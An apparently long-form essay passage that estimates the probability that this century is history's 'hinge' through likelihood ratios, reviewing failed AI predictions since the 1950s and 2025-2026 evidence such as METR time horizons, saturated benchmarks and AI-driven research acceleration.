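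The AI evidence raises the odds that our century is the hinge from 1:9,999 to 1:19, which is a likelihood ratio of about 526. The probability of seeing this evidence is about 20% if our century is the hinge and about 0.038% if it isn't, because on average only 3.8 of the other 9,999 centuries have such evidence. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, the starting probability falls to 1 in a million, but the ratio rises to about 52,600, so the probability that we live at the hinge is still 5%. The length of the future doesn't affect the result because the extra centuries have no AI evidence, and we know that we don't live in one of those.

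MacAskill's estimate in the 2019 essay fits the same formula, with 100,000 centuries, a *q* of 1 and false alarms in 1% of the other centuries. If that rate holds throughout, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and the formula gives his result of about 1 in 1,000. The length of the future matters in this version, because doubling it doubles the number of false alarms and halves the probability of H. Someone who accepts his prior but rejects his conclusion can therefore deny that a thousand other centuries will have evidence as good as ours.

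A constant rate is reasonable for the vague impression that one's own time is pivotal, which people could have in almost any age, but much less reasonable for the AI evidence. False alarms about the AI transition can only come before it happens, so a longer future after it adds none. Ord's declining prior is similar in that an early lock-in rules out a later one. So *k* depends mainly on how long the AI transition takes to arrive and how often informed people get its date wrong, which makes failed predictions since the 1950s relevant.

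With *N* out of the way, the dispute moves to *q* and *k*. The approximate probability of H is:

| | *k* = 0 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.01 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| *q* = 0.2 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| *q* = 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 4% |

The probability that the alarm is genuine is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), which corresponds to T, the claim that transformative AI is near. Setting *k* to 3 means being only 25% sure of T. Someone who is 90% sure has a *k* of about 0.11 and, with the same *q*, gets 18% for H. Because *q* is the chance that the AI transition is the time of greatest leverage, it roughly combines D and L, and the AI case can't make H more probable than *q*. In the same formula, a million simulated copies of the century of the AI transition would add a million to *k* and make H almost certainly false, though on Shulman's argument we should still act much as before.

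Most of the ratio of 526 comes from living soon after the invention of the computer, rather than from recent news about AI. Suppose the AI transition and the three false alarms all fall in the first ten centuries after that invention. Someone who knows only that they live in one of those ten centuries would already give H a probability of about 2%, up from 1 in 10,000, which is a ratio of about 204. The AI evidence then raises the probability from 2% to 5%, a ratio of only about 2.6.

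### The sceptic's reply about *q*

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and answer that it only moves the improbability into *q*. If the century of the AI transition is no more likely than any other to be the hinge, then *q* is 1 in 10,000, and the AI evidence does not change the probability of H. The model gives 5% because we assumed that century is 2,000 times as likely as the average century to be the hinge. Someone who finds it extraordinary that we would live at the hinge may find that assumption just as extraordinary.

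The two claims differ, however, because we have motives to overrate the chance that people living now are the most influential. *q* is about a kind of event rather than about us. An astronomer watching another planet's civilisation could estimate how likely its AI transition was to be its hinge, with no temptation to feel important. The astronomer also wouldn't treat all centuries alike, since few of them would contain anything that could plausibly settle the planet's future.

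So it makes more sense to spread the probability over kinds of events than over centuries. If AI and MacAskill's five later candidates get equal shares, *q* is 1 in 6, or about 17%. If half the total goes to events that nobody has thought of, *q* falls to 1 in 12, and with three false alarms the probability of H is about 2%. Equal shares are hard to defend because people drew up the list with AI already in mind and the candidates aren't independent. For example, AI might lead to a world government, and that government's constitution might be what lasts. A commenter on the 2019 essay suggested that *q* might be higher because very long futures may mostly lock in near their start, but wasn't sure what the best argument for this was. A good estimate of *q* needs reasons to think that advanced AI could lock in the long-run future and that people now could influence how it does so.

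## Past predictions of imminent machine intelligence that failed

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have predicted human-level machine intelligence within a few decades. Every prediction that named a date before 2020 failed, and sceptics see today's forecasts as the latest in a long series of false alarms. If they are right, these forecasts provide little evidence about T, the claim that transformative AI is near. But the false alarms are hard to count, partly because people repeat several famous predictions inaccurately.

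### The first wave, 1956 to 1973

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains the best-known early forecast. Herbert Simon had given the paper as a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. His evidence was a handful of programs, including one that played chess. A chess expert who had read about that program laughed at the prediction, according to a recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, which misdates the speech to 1956. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years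 after Simon's deadline.

Writers also often quote Simon's claim from 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. This reading seems too kind to Simon, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, and people could keep it even if machines were better at everything. Simon explicitly predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, and they could not.

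Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was then 33, and he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He probably did not make the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon by itself for months.

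Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would arrive in "four to four hundred years". But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or of Minsky agreeing before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

I. J. Good's prediction is the most relevant to the hinge hypothesis because it included a reason why AI might settle the future. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That is a fairly modest claim, since a person who gives events a 60% chance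 should expect to be wrong four times in ten. He also made more specific predictions. In 1959 he guessed it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he named 1978, reasoning that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that a machine like a human baby would then mostly be a matter of money. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than the date he had guessed in 1959.

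It is less clear how many people agreed with these men. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and 1973. The vast majority of early AI publications contained no prediction of how soon human-level AI would come. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the field's methods, which Muehlhauser thinks was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

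Muehlhauser thinks that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have fallen for the hype after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, are less confident that a careful outsider could have known whom to believe. They judge that the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, and that its authors deserved more trust than Dreyfus by every reasonable standard. If so, the first wave was a false alarm that could convince even well-informed people who weighed the evidence sensibly.

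### The 1972 survey, Lighthill and expert systems

By the early 1970s most of the field was no longer so optimistic. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. About 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) noted that the median answer, 50 years, was further off than in almost all later surveys, though the poll offered few options and some people may have rounded up. She also noted that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year answers failed in 2022, so only the 42% who expected human-level systems later than that could still be right.

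Researchers' public statements may not have matched their beliefs. In June 1972, ten prominent men from the field and related industries met at Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. They concluded that it was "too early" to speculate about the effects of machine intelligence on society. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this conclusion was disingenuous and partly motivated by worries about funding.

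Those worries were justified. The British Science Research Council, faced with a growing number of grant applications, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), gave the government its grounds for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding fell at around the same time. The Lighthill report was a sceptical response to a false alarm, though people sometimes list it as one. It came only about fifteen years after Simon's speech, which raised the first alarm.

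The second boom began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to narrow tasks. One configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain started programmes in response. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The Japanese project ended in the 1990s without producing a generally intelligent machine, and enthusiasm for expert systems collapsed.

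Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mainly about useful commercial products, and the evidence supports him. Investors who lost money on expert systems had reason to complain, but few experts had told them that human-level AI was near. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough comparable to the industrial revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

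### Predictions whose dates have not passed

Of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined, only three from 1971 to 1992 concern human-level AI, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extended the trend in computing power until it matched their estimates of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, object that such arguments work only if AI requires no new insights, because insights, unlike steady effort, are hard to predict.

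In the 1990s a close-knit group of futurists took up similar ideas. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to hold a conversation as convincingly as a person. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes eight futurists who made predictions before 2000, with a median date of 2031.

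It is too early to count the futurists' predictions from the 1990s as failures. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found them surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, the futurists will have been right three decades in advance. But an altruist who responded to them in 1995 by spending all their savings might still have acted too early, because an altruist who acted later would have known more about the systems that needed steering.

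### Studies of the whole record

Armstrong and Sotala made the first systematic attempt to test AI predictions. They used 257 predictions that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, which Armstrong reduced to a single date, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the number of years they gave until AI followed much the same distribution as in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that current predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

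The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data did not divide predictors into experts and non-experts. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used recorded how each prediction had been justified, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and the journalist Darrach counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by occupation. The share of predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers who work on general AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. A predictor's background therefore seems to matter, although the groups are very small.

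The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival fails once the predicted date passes, however good the reasoning. The fifteen failures were simply the predictions whose dates had passed by 2012.

AI Impacts, where Grace worked, removed from the data duplicates, surveys and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. People predicted similar waits for AI before and after 2000, which lends some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. But the six earliest predictions were unusually optimistic. All were below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts also found no sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since their age was almost entirely unrelated to the wait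 they predicted.

Public predictions probably exaggerate how alarmed the experts were. People with a striking forecast are more likely to publish it, and AI Impacts found that surveys give dates around a decade later than public statements by similar people. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that the median is another two decades or so too early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts. The predictions also aren't independent. Of the 65, Muehlhauser attributed 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to the 1990s futurists and 23 to one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He gives 29 for the remainder, but the total requires 19.) A co-founder of MIRI, which commissioned the collection, came from the same circle of 1990s futurists.

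Long-range forecasts in other fields aren't a much better guide. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to judge as right or wrong.

### How many false alarms

The number of false alarms depends on what counts as an alarm. For convenience, we divide the record from 1956 to 2015 into six decades. We leave out the decade since then because we don't yet know whether its alarm is false.

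If one confident expert or well-known futurist is enough to count as an alarm, probably every decade had one, though the evidence for the late 1970s and early 1980s is thin. If the leaders of the field must broadly agree, only the first two decades qualify. Even that is generous, since the 1972 survey found that just over a quarter of researchers expected human-level AI within 20 years. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky similarly thinks expectations were probably too high from 1956 to 1973, but he doesn't see a series of separate waves. He co-ran Open Philanthropy at the time and relies on Muehlhauser's review, so this isn't an independent finding. If an alarm requires measured performance near that of skilled people across many different tasks, none of the six decades had one. The programs of the 1960s solved simplified problems, and expert systems did one job each.

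The general form of Laplace's rule turns each count into a rate by adding one to the number of false alarms and dividing the result by the number of decades plus two. The rule can also give a starting probability for T, here the claim that transformative AI arrives in the next ten years. After 70 years of failed attempts, that probability is about 12%. If people had been trying for a thousand years, it would be about 1%. Karnofsky likewise argues that decades of failure do not settle the matter. He cites a 2021 Open Philanthropy report that refined the method and put the chance of human-level AI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

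Suppose, finally, that an alarm is certain when transformative AI is less than ten years away, and that there is a 20% chance that its arrival is the hinge, as in the earlier model. Then:

| What counts as an alarm | False alarms in six decades | Estimated rate | Likelihood ratio for T | Probability of T | Probability of H through AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confident individual | 6 | 88% | 1.1 | 14% | 3% |
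| Agreement among the field's leaders | 2 | 38% | 2.7 | 27% | 5% |
| Measured performance on many tasks | 0 | 13% | 8 | 53% | 11% |

The same history therefore gives likelihood ratios that differ by a factor of seven. The last row depends heavily on Laplace's rule, because six decades without a false alarm are too few to tell a true rate of 13% from one of 2%. At 2% the ratio would be 50.

Someone defending the last row must also justify that choice of description. Simon could have said in 1957 that no earlier decade had machines that played chess and proved theorems. Many of his colleagues believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, so by their own standard they had measured performance on the most important task. They were wrong about what chess performance measured. Performance on many unlike tasks is harder to dismiss than performance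 on one, but hindsight may still have shaped the description.

### Scepticism that failed

Some skeptics of machine intelligence have also been wrong. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers couldn't translate well because translation needs intuition, which they can't have, yet they now translate well. Dreyfus was right about the AI of the 1960s, but he was criticizing programs built on explicit rules, so his arguments are a poor guide to systems that work differently.

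More recently, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates when experts predicted AI would manage particular tasks with the dates when it apparently did. AI could write simple sorting algorithms in Python in 2021, five years earlier than predicted, and gave good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2022, four years early. Other predictions were too optimistic. The experts expected AI to beat the best human *Angry Birds* players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it had done neither when the article appeared.

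Forecasters who expected fast progress have a mixed record too. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. An analysis from July 2021 found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Since then the larger errors seem to have been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

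These failures of scepticism mostly concern test scores and particular tasks. Nobody who denied in 1960, 1980 or 2000 that human-level AI would arrive within ten years has been proved wrong. The recent errors still matter because they show that experts' forecasts of AI progress are not always too early. Adding a decade to every forecast made since 2020, because forecasts in the 1960s were too early, would often have made them less accurate.

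People who correctly predict AI progress can still be wrong about its consequences. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews says he once thought it a bad bet for people such as Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to stake their careers on AI. He now thinks the bet succeeded spectacularly, but he doesn't say that his mistake was failing to share their exact view of AI's dangers. Their success is evidence of good judgement about T, but much weaker evidence of good judgement about D, the claim that AI's arrival will settle the long-run future, because that prediction hasn't yet been tested.

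### What the failures take away from a true alarm

Simon was wrong about 1967 and Good about 1978 whether or not transformative AI arrives in 2035. Their failed predictions therefore don't count directly against the claim that transformative AI is imminent, beyond the modest effect of seventy years without success. They matter mainly because a higher rate of false alarms makes the present alarm weaker evidence.

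Failed predictions can normally lower the probability of T only so far. If a smoke alarm goes off every evening, the kitchen is no less likely to be on fire than if there were no alarm. In the first row of the table, where experts are almost always predicting AI, their predictions leave the probability of T at about its initial 12%. To push it lower, a sceptic would need a reason to think that such predictions are less common when AI is near than when it isn't. One possible reason is that hype can lead to disappointment and then funding cuts, as it did in the 1970s, so a boom might delay AI. That would make the predictions weak evidence against T, but only if the cuts come before the technology does.

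How much to discount the present alarm also depends on whether the old causes of error persist. Some, such as limited hardware, have gone. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 computer needed only more memory to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A smartphone from 2015 was about three million times faster than the 704. But optimists still choose to work on AI, researchers still need money, and a system that does well on a test may still fail at the job the test was meant to represent. Anyone who argues that the current alarm is different should be able to say which of these problems the new evidence avoids.

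An altruist deciding when to spend can lose out by trusting a mistaken prediction or by ignoring all predictions. Someone who believed Good's prediction in 1965 and spent everything at once would have missed the chance to invest the money, which at a real return of 5% a year would have grown about twentyfold by 2026. Spending it on a problem that almost nobody else was working on might have made up for some of that loss. Someone who learned from the 1970s to ignore all such predictions would still have the money, but would need some other way to tell when to use it.

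## How strongly the evidence of 2025 and 2026 points to transformative AI soon

Unlike the machines of earlier booms, the AI systems of the 2020s perform nearly as well as skilled people on many kinds of task. Measurements of that performance are now the main evidence for T, the claim that transformative AI is near. From here on, "near" means by 2036. People can easily overestimate how much these measurements support T, because very impressive machines could also exist in a world where transformative AI is still decades away.

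### Task horizons and their ceiling

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a research nonprofit. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI agents attempt them. For each agent, they fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

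Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures imply that the horizon doubled about every six months up to o1 and about every three and a half months after it.

The last of these values is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and failed too few to show clearly where its limits are. The long tasks are also the least well measured, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take.

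Errors in the human times matter less for T than their size suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but the doubling time by less than 10%. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast by about five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

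However, equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of task length. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore easier than it looked, but the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, which is the part of the trend that persuades people today, was not.

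The pace also surprised people who expected fast progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

If transformative AI is coming by 2036, a trend like this is close to certain, say 90%. If it is decades away, something must hold progress back, but the obstacle need not have shown up yet in tests of this kind. Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while much office work depends on other people and on shifting goals. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, works best where software can check the answer. We could therefore easily see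 this trend even if transformative AI is decades away, just as the 1960s had programs that played respectable chess. If the chance of seeing it in that case is 30%, the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who thinks an obstacle would almost always have shown up by now could defend 10% and a ratio of 9.

### Exhausted benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Other tests have run out of difficult questions too. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky 2025) observed that AI systems had reached human level on many new benchmarks much faster than expected, and that it had become hard to build a benchmark that stays difficult. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath,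 whose problems take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25%.

Those scores are already out of date. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then declared that tier saturated.

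AI systems would often reach top scores on benchmarks quickly whether or not transformative AI is near. People build a benchmark from questions that current systems fail, and AI companies can then train for it. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real applications. Still, the people who built many of these tests were trying to find something AI couldn't do, so they didn't pick the tasks after seeing AI master them.

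Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch reports that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in ECI corresponds to one doubling of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, close to METR's trend.

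This agreement makes it less likely that METR's trend is an accident of which tasks it chose. But someone who already knew the horizons could have predicted most of the rise in the ECI, so the ECI adds less new evidence than the horizons did. The exhausted benchmarks and the ECI together have a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2, given the horizons.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, now usually called recursive self-improvement, is the most direct route from today's systems to transformative AI within ten years. AI companies have begun to publish figures on it, and the strongest evidence comes from outside reviewers. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have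 improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*).

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR estimated the overall speed-up at a factor of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and only for abilities that are easy to measure.

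Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. The two figures can be compatible. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast, so further acceleration would depend on automating the remaining 45%. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

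Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders are therefore mostly weighing METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which counts in favour of that judgement. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

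In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The August statement is therefore weak evidence against T, since a speedup of 1.97 has much the same implications as a speedup of 2.

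Better objections concern the cause of the acceleration. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That need not contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the cause. More staff or more computing power for experiments could still have contributed, but most of the evidence that would show how much is secret.

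Even at a doubled pace, transformative AI could still be far off. If it was 40 years away at the old pace, it is now 20 years away, which is still after 2036. The evidence supports T mainly because the acceleration may compound, with each model shortening the work on the next. A speed-up of this size within a year seems perhaps 60% likely if transformative AI is near. If it is decades away, 20% seems reasonable, since AI could become a very good research assistant and then stop improving. That is another likelihood ratio of 3, and a reader who distrusts the redacted evidence should use a lower one.

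### The gap between tests and reliable work

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its agents fail to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish its researchers' real tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

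Naam uses this kind of data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the ECI to METR's scale give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected some difference, because an expert who knows the project can often work much faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison. But that difference in speed, perhaps a factor of 10, doesn't explain the whole gap.

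The gap matters more for T if it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the figures for real work and benchmarks both doubled every four months, real work would lag by about 20 months, a minor delay for a claim about 2036. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

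OpenAI's figures look better for T at lower success rates. In October its agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four. At March's 23% success rate, the length of task they could do more than doubled in seven months. So agents are taking on much longer tasks, but their reliability on short ones has not improved as much. A 35% success rate is useful to a company that can check results cheaply and try again, but even 80% is poor for work where a hidden mistake is expensive.

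The 80% figure is also sensitive to small errors. Success falls from 80% to 46% as task length rises from 16 minutes to about three hours, or three and a half doublings, which is roughly 10 percentage points per doubling. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible or badly described, the estimated length could be wrong by a factor of two. Naam adjusts for such tasks at OpenAI. It would take an error of about 50 points to remove the whole gap, so the gap is probably real.

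In METR's latest tests, models were also weaker outside well-defined tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of them clearly useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

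There is more evidence that researchers are busier than that they are finishing research faster. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that the rise in research activity at OpenAI doesn't by itself show that scientific progress is faster. Agents still struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

If transformative AI were decades away, we would expect all this with a probability of perhaps 80%. If it were near, the probability might still be 40%, because machines could master checkable work first and judgement a few years later. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, which halves the odds of T. Multiplying it by the two ratios of 3 and the ratio of 1.2 gives about 5.4 for all the evidence. Each ratio is a rough judgement that takes the earlier evidence as given, so multiplying them should not count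 any evidence twice. The ratios also compare arrival by 2036 with arrival decades later. Against arrival in 2040, the same evidence would have a ratio close to 1.

### Why forecasters still disagree by decades

Forecasters with access to the same public measurements give very different dates. On Metaculus, the typical forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. Together, these two forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

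Much of this difference comes from the definitions. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A system could fall short of that standard in one occupation, such as diplomacy, and still automate most scientific research, and so change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The institute's date could therefore be much later than the date of transformative AI. Metaculus's weaker milestone could be met years before transformative AI, since a machine that meets it might not change much. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, so the wording alone can move a forecast by that much.

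Forecasters also disagree about what happens next. Naam notes that in the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, from 2025, agents would by now be completing software tasks several months long. He calculates that those tasks are more than 100 times as long as the ones real agents can complete, though the project has since updated its forecasts. Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, and measurements made in 2026 cannot refute that.

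The companies' targets deserve less weight than any of these forecasts. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but a target also serves to attract staff and investors. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compares relying only on AI researchers for forecasts to relying on solar energy or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting a technology takes different skills from building it.

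### The burden of proof in 2021

Before most of these measurements existed, people debated how good the evidence for T would have to be. In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He used the term mainly for systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Many people found such claims too wild to take seriously without extremely strong arguments.

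He argued that this reaction usually rests on an unstated prior probability. Someone who doubts that a new company will be the next Google, for example, is thinking of the many start-ups that weren't. Once people state the comparison, they can ask whether it is the right one and how much evidence would overcome it. For the claim that this century is the most important, he began with a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, then argued for the upper end because people might well launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation within the next thousand centuries. By his own account, that was still about 100 times lower than the probability he wanted to defend, so he still had a burden of proof to meet.

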